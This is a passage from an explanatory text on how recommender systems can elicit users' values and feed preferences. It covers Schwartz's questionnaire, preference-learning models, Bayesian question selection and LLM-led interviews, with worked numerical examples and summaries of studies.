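Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the 57-item questionnaire on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions. They first measured how closely the three answers for each value agreed, using Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as agreement increases. It averaged 0.70 across the 19 values, but was only 0.47 for humility and 0.58 for personal security. For the four broad groups of values, it averaged 0.84 and was at least 0.70 in every cultural group. A platform could therefore be fairly confident that someone leans towards conservation, but much less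 confident that humility in particular matters to them.

Across all 49 groups combined, the values fell around the circle in exactly the predicted order. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the prediction had been revised to fit earlier data. In 2012 Schwartz and his co-authors expected tolerance and the other universal values to lie next to independent thought, but in all 15 of their samples caring and dependability lay there instead. Respondents distinguished achievement, wealth and power over people well in only about half of the 49 groups. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the questionnaire measured all 19 values consistently among 9,590 people in China.

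Average scores on the questionnaire can't be compared between countries. The same underlying priority may produce a higher rating in Ghana than in Poland, so Schwartz and Cieciuch decline to publish norms. A recommender can avoid this problem by using only the order of a person's own values, rather than, for example, promoting tradition for everyone who scores above a worldwide average.

Close agreement between a person's three answers on one day is weak evidence that they will answer the same way next year. Lee, Sneddon and colleagues (2019) provide some evidence on this in *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach*. They had people repeat a best–worst questionnaire and found the answers reliable. But major life changes can alter a person's values. Borg and Bardi mention earlier research in which people's priorities shifted when they emigrated.

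*Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes testing a short values questionnaire in interviews with 21 people in Germany. Several Ukrainian refugees asked whether they should answer as the person they had been before the war or as the person they were now, so the researchers added the word "now" to the instructions. A platform could reasonably ask its questions again when a user moves to another country.

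Their questionnaire, which the European Social Survey adopted for its 2025–26 round, covers all 19 values in only 20 items, a more realistic length for an app. Achievement has two items and every other value has one, so misreading one sentence can determine a value's score. The survey's previous questionnaire had 21 items for the ten original values and an average alpha of 0.57, compared with 0.76 for the same ten values in the 57-item questionnaire.

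### Sliders

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used the 57-item questionnaire in one of their experiments and replaced it with sliders like Ines's in another. The sliders move in steps of 0.25, and a definition of the value appears beside each one. Users need to move only the ones they care about, and the settings don't need centring. Users can also set a slider to −1 to show that they want fewer posts about a value such as power. The portraits can't express this, because someone who is "not like" a person who wants power may be indifferent to posts about it.

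In exchange, users have to understand abstract labels, which the portraits were designed to spare them. The researchers suspect that "Caring" is easier to grasp than independent action. They replaced many of Schwartz's terms with plainer ones, but some of these can mislead. "Respect", their name for not upsetting others, could easily suggest being respected. They call the self-enhancement group "Personal Growth", although it contains achievement, power, wealth and reputation. Schwartz's theory places most of the values that express growth on the other side of the circle, and groups power and reputation with protecting oneself against threats. A user who wanted language lessons and turned up everything under "Personal Growth" would therefore be turning up the wrong values.

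Sliders also assume that people can weigh each value separately. A user could set all 19 to 1, which would bring back Marta's problem with raw ratings and favor the posts that express the most values. Turning up two opposing values, such as stimulation and tradition, can make sense. According to the theory, people can't usually pursue both in the same action, but a feed can include one post about skydiving and another about a village feast.

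### From a person's life to a person's feed

People may live by a value without wanting to read about it. Someone who values personal security, for example, might not want a feed full of stories about burglaries. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that what users want in their feeds may differ from their personal values, although their participants often chose slider settings that matched their values.

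Schwartz's theory gives no reason to expect a close match either, because he argues that a value's effect on an action depends on its relevance to that action as well as its importance to the person, and that most actions involve several values at once. Of the ten values in the European survey that Borg and Bardi analysed, tradition had the highest correlation with attending religious services, at 0.27, and pleasure had the highest correlation with meeting friends, at 0.21. A person's preferences about posts are at least as specific as these activities, so a questionnaire about life in general can probably predict them only in part.

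A platform could instead ask users about the feed itself, but answers to specific questions can depend on recent events. Schwartz describes a survey in which people choose among goals for their country, and researchers use their choices to classify them as materialist or post-materialist. When prices are rising quickly, more people count as materialist if one of the goals is "fighting rising prices" than if it is "creating more jobs", and the reverse happens when unemployment is high. Similarly, if users answer a question about crime posts the week after a burglary on their street, their answers may reflect the burglary more than their values.

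A designer could use the general questionnaire to set the sliders' starting positions and let people adjust them after seeing the result. This would work well for the nurse, who could turn caring down in the evening. It would help the person who dreads burglaries less. An LLM could reasonably give a neighbour's account of a break-in and advice on choosing a lock the same high score for personal security, so the slider would move both.

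## How can a system learn from comparisons and choose its next question?

A system can estimate how much weight someone gives to each value by showing them pairs of posts and having them pick the one they would rather see. Unlike a questionnaire about their life or a slider with an abstract label, these comparisons are about the feed itself, and users don't have to know what "independent action" means. But a single choice reveals little, and people soon tire of answering, so the system has to learn as much as possible from each answer and choose questions whose answers will be informative.

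### From choices to weights

Suppose an LLM has given each post a list of value scores, v, and the person has a list of weights, w. The utility of a post, meaning how much the person wants to see it, is the weighted sum

u = w · v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Ines's app used the same sum to match posts to her profile. There she set the weights herself, whereas here the system has to infer them. It can't assume that she always picks the post with the higher utility, because people waver when two options are close. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the difference in utility into a probability:

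P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

Suppose Ines's weights are 0.5 for caring and 0.25 for achievement. One post scores 4 for caring and 1 for achievement, and another scores 1 and 4. The first post's utility is 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25, and the second's is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.5. The difference is 0.75, so she picks the first post with probability 0.68. About one time in three she picks the second, and a system that learned only from that choice would wrongly infer that she values achievement more than caring.

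Doubling both weights would keep the posts in the same order but raise the probability to 0.82. The size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently she chooses as well as what she prefers.

Comparing posts can reveal that a person wants less of a value, which best–worst scaling of values can't reveal. If Ines keeps choosing posts that express no values over posts that score 5 for power, her weight for power must be negative.

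The Plackett–Luce model extends the rule to full rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks a favourite from the whole set, then from what remains, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking post i is exp(uᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(u) for all the posts still available. If a third post has a utility of 0.5, Ines puts the caring post first with probability 0.61 and then the achievement post second with probability 0.73, so the whole order has a probability of about 0.44. With only two posts, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry.

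A question that offers more options yields more information but takes more effort to answer. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, simulated users who chose among films according to this formula. The better methods removed 90 per cent of the initial shortfall in recommendation quality after five or six questions when each question offered two films, and after three or four when each offered five.

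### What each answer changes

To infer the weights, a system can start with several candidate users and give each a probability. After each answer, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each candidate's probability by the chance that the candidate would have given that answer, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

A simple example has only two types of user, equally common. One mainly wants posts about caring and the other mainly wants posts about achievement. The system shows a new user the notice about the bicycle repair day and asks whether she would like more posts like it. The first type says yes with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. If she says yes, multiplying each type's starting probability by its probability of saying yes gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the first type and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the second. The probability that she is the first type therefore rises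 from 0.5 to 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. A yes to a second question with the same answer probabilities raises it to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, while a no to that question returns it to 0.5.

This arithmetic counts the second answer as new evidence. If the second question showed another notice for the same repair day, she would probably say yes again for the same reason, and the system would become far too confident.

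### Which question is worth asking?

Some questions separate the two types much better than others. To compare questions, a system can measure its uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. For a probability p, the formula is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Before the first question, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Whichever answer the user gives, one type ends up with a probability of 0.9, which leaves an uncertainty of H(0.9), or 0.47 bits. The question's expected information gain, meaning the average over the possible answers, is 0.53 bits. If the types would say yes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the gain is only 0.03 bits. The system would need eleven agreeing answers to such questions to be as sure as it would be after two agreeing answers to questions like the first.

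A good question is also less informative once the system has learned something. The expected gain from another question of the better kind is 0.21 bits after one yes and 0.03 bits after two.

A question can have an unpredictable answer and still reveal little. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which a language model has to guess a celebrity. Expected information gain can also be calculated as the uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the system already knew who the person was. "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is almost as unpredictable, but it scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits, because knowing that the celebrity is, for example, Barack Obama hardly helps predict the answer. On a feed, asking a user to compare two posts with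 identical value scores has the same problem. Under every possible set of weights, the user is equally likely to choose either post, so the answer is as unpredictable as it can be but reveals nothing about the user's values.

Choudhury and colleagues also tested this on the film tastes of 200 simulated users, asking each one five questions. Choosing questions only by how unpredictable the answers were worked no better than letting the language model make up questions unaided, but choosing them by expected information gain led to better recommendations.

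A question may yield information that doesn't help with the decision at hand. If none of today's posts expresses tradition, learning Ines's exact weight for tradition won't improve today's feed. Vendrov and colleagues therefore prefer to measure how much a question is likely to improve the best available recommendation. That makes sense for someone who wants a film for tonight, but information gain seems a safer measure for a value profile that a person will use for years, since nobody knows which values next month's posts will express.

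The calculation also takes a lot of computing, because a catalogue of a million books contains about 500 billion pairs. Vendrov and colleagues avoid checking them all by starting with two imaginary books, adjusting their features step by step to make the question more useful, and then looking for suitable real ones. Their programs took at most three seconds to find a pair. Because readers may not know either book, the researchers also devised questions about a few features, such as whether the reader prefers comedy or drama when everything else is equal.

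### Putting the questions into words

All these formulas need a list of features, and somebody has to phrase the questions. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 for both tasks in OPEN, a system for news. GPT-4 first lists ten features that may matter to readers, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. OPEN then combines the features two at a time into 45 options, and from the 990 possible pairs of options it picks the pair with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 turns this pair into an ordinary question, with an invented article to illustrate each option.

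OPEN keeps track of the answers with a particle filter. It generates a set of imaginary users, each with their own weights for the features, and after every answer it gives more influence to those who would probably have answered the same way. It then generates a new set based on the adjusted one. The features in this experiment included topics such as science, but the mathematics would be the same for Schwartz's 19 values.

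Handa and colleagues recruited 39 to 48 people for each version of the system. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between two real *New York Times* articles 15 times. The researchers scored each version by how much, and how quickly, its predictions of these choices improved. OPEN's questions beat comparisons that GPT-4 generated without the mathematics, and OPEN's weights predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers. The wording of the questions also affected the predictions, which were much worse in a version where people had to interpret the lists of features themselves, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

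The researchers also asked people to rank the ten features by importance, and these rankings predicted their choices less well than the learned weights did, partly because a ranking doesn't show how much more one feature matters than the next. Ines's weights are 0.5 for caring and 0.25 for achievement, so she would prefer a post that scores 5 for achievement alone to one that scores 2 for caring alone, by 1.25 to 1.00. If her weight for achievement were 0.1, she would still rank the two values in the same order, but she would prefer the caring post, by 1.00 to 0.50.

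*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) describes PEBOL, a system that doesn't need a fixed list of features. PEBOL keeps two running totals for each item, one of evidence that the user would like it and one of evidence against. Both start at 1, and the item's estimated appeal is the first total divided by the sum of the two. PEBOL asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user wants an animated film, and a small language model then scores how strongly each film's description implies "animated". If the user says yes and the model gives 0.9 for *The Lion King* and 0.1 for *Titanic*, the totals for *The Lion King* become 1.9 and 1.1. Its estimated appeal rises from 0.50 to 0.63, while that of *Titanic* falls to 0.37.

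PEBOL has to divide its questions between films that look promising and films about which it has little evidence. This is a standard problem in Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the best option with as few tests as possible. One solution Austin and colleagues try is Thompson sampling. For each film, the software draws a random number from the range of appeal scores consistent with the evidence, and bases its next question on the film with the highest number. A film with little evidence has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest number. As the evidence grows, the software increasingly chooses films the user probably likes. GPT-3.5 then names a feature of the chosen film in no more than three words and writes a question about it.

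In the tests, GPT-3.5 also simulated 100 users, each of whom liked exactly one item in a catalogue of 100. A system scored 1 if the liked item came first in its ten recommendations, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on, with 0 if it was missing. After ten questions about restaurants, PEBOL averaged 0.27, compared with 0.17 for Gemini-Pro and 0.12 for GPT-3.5, which both held the conversation without PEBOL's mathematics. PEBOL's lead over Gemini-Pro was smaller for films (0.18 to 0.15) and almost disappeared for recipes (0.17 to 0.16).

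Much of PEBOL's advantage depended on a list of the features it had already asked about. Without that list, its score for restaurants fell to 0.16. PEBOL's estimates also apply to particular items, which works for films but less well for a social feed, where most of today's posts will be stale by tomorrow. Weights for values, by contrast, can carry over to new posts.

### When to stop asking

A system that tracks its own uncertainty can stop asking questions once further answers are unlikely to change much, as in the example where the expected gain fell from 0.53 bits to 0.03, whereas a fixed questionnaire asks everyone the same number of questions. Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, tested this on the World Values Survey, an international survey on topics including religion, politics, ethics and trust. They used answers from 5,652 people in the United States and Britain and set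 aside 848 of these people for the test.

VISTA summarizes a person's answers as a profile of 32 numbers, each with a measure of uncertainty. It uses the Bradley–Terry rule for questions with two possible answers and a form of Plackett–Luce for those with more. At each step it picks the question that should reveal the most about the person's answers to other questions. It stops when the expected information from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of that from the first question.

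On average, VISTA asked 8.1 of 131 questions, or 6 per cent, before stopping. It achieved 94 per cent of the improvement in predictions that a person's full set of answers would have brought. A standard adaptive test achieved at most 42 per cent. That test places everyone on a single scale, which is probably too simple for values that form a circle in Schwartz's theory.

These percentages make the benefit look larger than it is. The two methods differed by only 1.65 percentage points of accuracy, so even the full questionnaire must have improved predictions by only about 3 points. In a second survey, of Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world, VISTA needed a quarter of the questions to keep 62.5 per cent of the improvement. In both cases, the respondents had already answered every question and the researchers gave VISTA their recorded answers one at a time, so no one actually took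 a shortened survey.

VISTA uses the profile to adjust the internal calculations of a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so that the model gives the answers this person would give. A recommender could also use such a profile to rank a feed, but Xu and colleagues did not test that, and they warn that people's values predict their behaviour only modestly.

### Learning about newcomers from other people

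A system faces a cold start when it has no data about a new user. In the example, each type of user began with a probability of 0.5, but other people's answers usually provide a better starting point. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CAPE, which uses complete profiles to learn which preferences tend to go together. It then asks a new user five questions and predicts their other preferences. If someone rejects a conversational tone, for instance, CAPE raises the probability that they want formal definitions and asks about those next.

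Bose and colleagues used CAPE to tailor a language model's answers to simulated users. On their scale, 0 is an answer written without any information about the user and 100 is one written with the full profile. CAPE averaged 80.8, while a language model that had learned to ask questions by trial and error averaged 68.5. Assuming that everyone had average preferences, without asking anything, averaged 75.5, so CAPE's five questions added only about 5 points. Nearly all of that gain depended on the learned links between preferences. Choosing the questions adaptively instead of at random saved about one question per person.

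Schwartz's circle describes similar links between values, so a system could use one answer to estimate several weights.

The starting point also made a large difference in *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026), which compares a new system with OPEN and PEBOL. Simulated investors chose among 75 portfolios, and regret measured how far the recommended portfolio fell short of the best one. After one question, GUIDE's average regret was 0.278, against 0.678 for OPEN and 0.651 for PEBOL. After five questions, it was 0.038, less than a tenth of theirs. But GUIDE ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other two on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which may explain some of the gap.

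GUIDE can ask several kinds of questions, but a version limited to comparisons started equally well, at 0.279. Both versions took their initial estimates from a survey of real investors and began by finding out which considerations mattered to the user. Versions without one or both of these features started above 0.44.

A system that relies on other people's answers is more likely to misjudge a user who is unlike them. Suppose a survey leads the system to start with a probability of 0.95 for the wrong type of user. One contrary answer to a good question lowers it to 0.68, and a second lowers it to 0.19. A system that stopped after one question would still choose the wrong type. Longer questionnaires don't fully solve this. When a person's view differed from the most common one in the World Values Survey, VISTA predicted it correctly only 41 per cent of the time, even with all their other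 available answers.

### When people don't fit the formula

People can also contradict themselves. In two studies with 30 and 82 participants, reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On pairs that divided opinion, people departed from their usual choice about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. On easy pairs in the larger study, they did so no more than about 1 per cent of the time. Choosing between posts is much less serious, and people may give it less thought.

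Such slips can reduce how much the system learns from a question. If 15 per cent of the answers in the two-type example flipped at random, the two types' chances of answering yes would change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.78 and 0.22, and the expected gain would fall from 0.53 bits to 0.24. If the system ignored the slips, two agreeing answers would still take its estimate to 0.99, when the evidence justified only 0.93.

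Bradley–Terry already allows for one kind of inconsistency, wavering between posts of similar utility. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated moral choices in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* and found that a Bayesian method for choosing questions still beat random questions when people wavered in this way. When the weights varied from one answer to the next, the method did better only if the variation was small. If a person's preferences changed drastically partway through and there were many features, the chosen questions did no better than random ones, and sometimes worse, because the system had chosen them using answers that no longer applied.

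Weights can also depend on the situation. Bose and colleagues point out that the same person may want rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology. Ines might enjoy posts about achievement in the morning and avoid them late at night. If a system pooled her answers, it could estimate a weight near zero, as if she never cared about achievement. Separate profiles for morning and night would fix this, but she would have to answer more questions.

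A weighted sum also assumes that each value adds the same amount to a post's score, whatever else the post expresses. Ines may like achievement in posts that also show caring, such as one congratulating a friend, and dislike it in posts that don't, such as a stranger's boast. No single weight for achievement can raise the first kind and lower the second. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who followed rules like this and tried to learn their preferences with a weighted sum. The predictions stayed poor, and choosing the questions carefully made little difference.

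A designer could add a separate score for achievement combined with caring, but would have to think of that combination in advance. Tiwari and colleagues used GUIDE to ask about rules as well as weights. A strict rule removes every option that breaks it, and a softer one counts against them. But they measured success by a weighted sum, so their experiment can't show how well the rules would serve someone whose preferences don't fit a weighted sum.

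Ines could explain her exception in a sentence if the system let her. In Handa and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 made far better predictions from people's replies to open-ended questions than from their answers to comparisons. Comparisons worked better only when the predictions came from OPEN's learned weights.

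## Can people describe what they want in their own words?

Ines can state her exception about achievement in one sentence: "I like seeing people congratulate a friend, but not strangers boasting." A written description can also set conditions or ask for a certain tone. A questionnaire's designer couldn't anticipate all such wishes, but an LLM can try to apply whatever the user writes.

People do describe what they want in their own words when a tool lets them. In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026) gave 15 people a tool for building feeds from written requests on Bluesky, a social network that lets outside developers supply feeds. Of the 36 feeds they built, 23 asked for particular formats or kinds of content, 14 set limits on language or place, and six referred to the person's own network, for example by asking for new accounts followed by people they already follow.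 One participant wanted to see researchers' posts about their work but not their posts about politics. Another had tried muting football keywords to avoid one academic's posts about the sport, but found this too coarse.

### What "funny but not mean" leaves open

Suppose Ines asks for posts that are "funny but not mean". An app would have trouble applying this request to some posts. A comedian's joke about a minister's speech may be unkind to the minister, but Ines may think it's fine to mock politicians. Two friends may trade insults that they both enjoy but that look hostile to a stranger. A nurse's joke about a death on her ward mocks nobody, but Ines may not want to read it. A friend's announcement of a new job is neither funny nor mean, so it's unclear whether the app should leave it out.

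Ines also hasn't said how to weigh funniness against meanness. An LLM might rate one joke 9 for funniness and 3 for meanness, and another 5 for funniness and 0 for meanness. If "not mean" is a strict rule, only the second joke appears. If each point of meanness cancels one point of funniness, the first joke ranks higher, by 6 to 5. If each cancels two, the second joke ranks higher, by 5 to 3.

Ines could settle most of these cases quickly if she saw the posts, but she didn't think of them while typing. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the articulation gap in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*. One of their participants asked for live game updates, injury reports and trade rumours without naming a sport, and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. The researchers connect the gap with two findings from psychology. People tend to think they understand something in detail until they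 have to explain it step by step, and when they make plans, they picture things going well and overlook what could go wrong. Librarians have long handled a similar problem with the "reference interview", in which they treat a reader's first question as provisional and ask follow-up questions to find out what the reader needs.

### Letting a language model ask the questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had an LLM interview people about their preferences, an approach they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 asked each person questions for five minutes, taking earlier answers into account. It then used the conversation to predict how that person would judge new cases. GATE instructs GPT-4 to ask the most informative question it can, whereas OPEN calculates how informative a question is.

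The researchers tried three types of question. In the first, GPT-4 made up an example and asked the person to judge it, such as whether they would read an article on fusion cooking. The second was a yes-or-no question, such as whether they enjoyed articles about health. The third was open-ended, such as what hobbies they had and why.

They tested each type on three subjects: which online articles a person would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. For comparison, other participants wrote a description of their preferences without being asked any questions. For articles, two further groups labelled real examples. The 388 participants were split into groups of about 20 to 30.

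The researchers scored each method by the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, the method scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. They measured how much, and how quickly, this score improved on GPT-4's guesses without any information about the person. Yes-or-no questions beat written descriptions on all three subjects, although the difference for stealing bread could have been due to chance. For articles, GATE's questions, particularly the open ones, also beat having people label real examples. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

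People overestimated how well their written descriptions covered their preferences. On a seven-point scale, they rated this coverage at 5.3 for articles before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For views on stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One person wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". In the email test, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the descriptions than with no information, though this may have been noise.

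### An interview about a feed

Popowski and colleagues designed an interview specifically for social media. Their system uses GPT-5 and begins with whatever description the user has already written. The interview then has three main stages:

1. **Purpose.** The interviewer asks what the user wants from the feed and how they want to feel while reading it.
2. **Topics.** It asks which subjects belong in the feed, including neighbouring ones the user may not have considered, and which would be distracting or upsetting.
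3. **Qualities.** It asks about matters such as tone, depth, and whether posts should give facts or opinions.

The interviewer asks one question at a time, ideally two or three per stage, and makes clear that the user needn't have a preference. After each answer, the user marks the preference as essential, preferred or mildly preferred. GPT-5 then checks whether it has enough information to move on. At the end, the user can add or correct anything before GPT-5 writes a specification.

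The specification describes what kinds of post deserve each rating. For "funny but not mean", it might look like this, with invented examples in the last column:

| Rating | General meaning | Posts in Ines's specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | Best | Clever jokes at nobody's expense, or at the writer's own |
| 0.5–0.7 | Meets the essential requirements but misses other preferences | Weak puns, obviously friendly teasing |
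| 0.3–0.5 | Misses an essential requirement but has some value | Witty satire with one cruel line |
| 0.1–0.2 | Has something good and nothing excluded | Cheerful posts that aren't funny |
| 0 | Avoid | Mockery of private individuals |

The system applies this to posts in two steps. GPT-5 first writes a short, broad description of the topics that might be relevant and uses it to discard unsuitable posts. It then rates the remaining posts from 0 to 1 against the full specification to determine their order. When the researchers combined the steps, posts on topics that users had ruled out could still get high ratings for their other qualities. The first step would probably not help Ines much, because people can be funny about any topic.

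In the main experiment, 400 American users of X first wrote a description of a feed they would like. Half then went through the interview. The other half wrote a second description with guidance on what to consider, including the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel, and what to avoid. The system built a feed from each participant's first description and another from their interview or second description, using up to 20,000 Bluesky posts. Participants saw the two feeds side by side in random order and rated the top 20 posts in each.

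After the interview, 48 per cent preferred the new feed, 29 per cent preferred the one from their first description, and 23 per cent were neutral. Among those who received only guidance, 33 per cent preferred the new feed, 28 per cent the old one, and 37 per cent neither. That group showed no clear gain, and several people said their two feeds were almost the same.

The improvement in the posts themselves was modest. Participants liked 56 per cent of the posts in the interview feed and disliked 22 per cent, compared with 50 and 28 per cent in the feed from their first description. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more liked post and one fewer disliked post. The interview took longer than writing with guidance, and a few people complained about waiting for GPT-5, but participants found it no more mentally demanding. They also felt slightly less frustrated and more successful.

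The interview helped most when people had distinct preferences they had left out. The participant who got the soccer posts named four American leagues and organisations when the interviewer asked which sports to include, and liked the new feed much more. Another had asked for news of "my community" without saying where it was. Others hadn't thought to exclude advertising links or posts about sick dogs.

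For other people, the extra detail made the feed worse. Some found it repetitive. One Star Wars fan got more Star Wars posts from the original description, because the interview had added requirements that few available posts met. The system also rates each post separately, so if Ines wanted mostly jokes with some news from friends, it couldn't maintain that balance.

Extra detail can hide what matters to users, as a test of an earlier version of the system showed. Among 102 participants, those who were interviewed liked more of the posts in their new feed (67 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for feeds based on first descriptions), but only 40 per cent preferred that feed overall, and 38 per cent preferred the original. One participant had asked for positive posts that would help them learn and enjoy life. The interview turned this into 170 words that focused on fashion, and the participant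 preferred the original feed because it was more positive. The researchers later had users rate the importance of each answer and told the interviewer to avoid excessive detail. Participants in the larger study then clearly preferred the interview feed, although the study's design also differed in other ways.

The main experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of GPT-5's writing. The interview produced a detailed specification with graded examples, while the comparison feeds used whatever participants had typed. The experiment could have tested this with a third group, for whom GPT-5 expanded their first descriptions into the same format without asking them anything. Participants might also have recognised the interview feed and favoured it because they had put more work into it. They judged the feeds in a single session, so we don't know whether they would still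 have preferred the interview feed a month later.

### Building a feed and living with it

People used Bonsai for longer, a median of 11 days. Princeton Engineering's *What happens when social media users take back control?* gives the example of a request for funny posts about dogs and news of Arsenal football club, with nothing distressing or political. Bonsai uses four modules to turn such a request into a feed, and GPT-4o does the parts that require reading.

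The planning module suggests sources, such as accounts, hashtags, searches and existing feeds, and splits the request into separate preferences. The user can edit all of these and decide, for example, whether political posts should appear less often or never. The sourcing module collects up to 100 posts per source from the previous four days, then checks for new ones every half hour.

The curating module rates each post from 0 to 10 against the user's preferences. Posts of a kind the user strongly prefers get 8 to 10, kinds the user hasn't mentioned get 3 or 4, and kinds the user never wants to see get 0 and are filtered out.

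The ranking module orders the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, then combines the three orderings using a weighted Borda count. In a simple version with three posts, first place in an ordering is worth two points, second place one and last place none. Suppose a dog joke comes first for relevance but last for recency and popularity, while an Arsenal report comes first for recency and second for the other two. If relevance counts for 80 per cent and the others for 10 per cent each, the joke wins by 1.6 to 1.1. With equal weights, the report wins by 1.33 to 0.67. The user chooses from four presets with different weights. Popularity depends on everyone's likes, replies and reposts, so Bonsai can rank posts without predicting what this user will click on.

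Participants used Bonsai to find new material as well as to avoid unwanted posts. One said it showed posts from accounts they would never otherwise have encountered. Fifteen of the 36 feeds included instructions to remove or reduce something ("How well can people build their own filters?" covers such requests in detail). Several people also felt freer to like and reply to posts because these actions no longer affected what they saw next.

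To check how well Bonsai followed instructions, seven people compared samples of posts from 14 of the feeds with the users' requests. They judged that 70 per cent of the posts were relevant, 16 per cent were irrelevant, and 7 per cent were posts the users had asked not to see.

Getting started was easy. One participant who had used other feed-building tools said that Bonsai produced an almost finished feed in five minutes, a job that would otherwise have taken hours. But keeping a feed useful took more effort than people were used to. Four participants put in a lot of work and thought it worthwhile, and five were satisfied after minor edits. The first feed fell short for the other six, who either stopped using it or built another with more success. Some had asked for things Bonsai couldn't supply. For example, it couldn't select posts from local people because it had no data on users' locations.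 Others weren't sure what to edit because they couldn't tell which source a post had come from.

Some wishes were hard to put into words. One participant tried to describe their sense of humour and found it "pretty hard to do". Another cited a judge's remark that he couldn't define pornography but knew it when he saw it. People like this might do better by pointing to posts they like. *When and How to Ask* (2026) reports that people mostly preferred questions about features early in a conversation with a recommender, but that no single type of question worked well throughout. Ines could start with "funny but not mean" and convey the rest by reacting to examples.

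Some participants knew what they wanted but felt uncomfortable writing it down. One wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to ask for this when the people living through the conflict couldn't look away. A system that relies only on written requests would miss this wish.

The study had only 15 participants, nearly all academics, and no comparison group, so it can't show how many people would find Bonsai worth the effort. People who already knew how to build feeds or had a specific one in mind seemed more willing to persist. El Malki and colleagues suggest letting users make changes in the feed itself, and combining their written requests with preferences inferred from their behaviour.

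### Asking about real choices

An interviewer can also ask why a person wants something. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a GPT-4 chatbot that interviews people about their values. The interviews were meant to guide how language models behave, but the same method could help someone describe the feed they want.

They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use to make choices and that matter for more than practical reasons. For someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, being open is only a practical requirement. Wanting a place where the two of them can talk intimately expresses a value. This definition ties values to particular situations, whereas Schwartz's values hold across situations.

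People asked directly about their values tend to answer with slogans, rules or goals, so the chatbot asks what they pay attention to when making a relevant choice. If someone states a rule, it can ask what good the rule protects. If they can't answer, it can ask about a time when they lived by the value, or about someone they admire and what that person would notice. It then checks that the person values these criteria for their own sake and writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of the criteria. The person can edit the card until they are satisfied.

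The chatbot might ask Ines about a joke she was glad someone made. She remembers her uncle teasing her cousin at a birthday party and checking that the cousin was laughing too. So "not mean" may depend on whether the person being joked about would enjoy it. That allows friendly teasing, which a rule against insults would exclude. An LLM would still have to guess from the text whether the person was laughing.

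Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 Americans, who chose one of three difficult questions and discussed how a chatbot should answer it. One question came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Ninety-seven per cent of participants ended up with a values card, including some who had begun with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". Afterwards, 89 per cent said the process represented them well, and those who began with ideological statements were as likely as others to think their cards expressed what they cared about. Participants also said they had a clearer idea of what mattered to them, but they might have said the same if the interviewer had talked them into something.

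### When the interviewer suggests the answer

The questions in Popowski and colleagues' interviews often came with examples, and participants frequently repeated those examples, sometimes by copying and pasting. Examples save effort and help people who don't know what to ask for. But if the interviewer asks Ines whether she likes puns, dry wit or absurd stories, she may pick one of the three and never mention that she most enjoys funny things children say.

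Popowski and colleagues argue that people often form preferences during the conversation instead of retrieving them from memory. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that AI agents should elicit people's preferences and also help people construct them. On this view, an interviewer can't avoid influencing the answer, so users should be able to revise the interviewer's suggestions easily.

The summary of what a user says can also add restrictions the user didn't state. One participant in Popowski and colleagues' earlier study said they would like comedy that wasn't mean-spirited or bigoted. The summary was for light humour "without mockery", which would also exclude good-natured satire.

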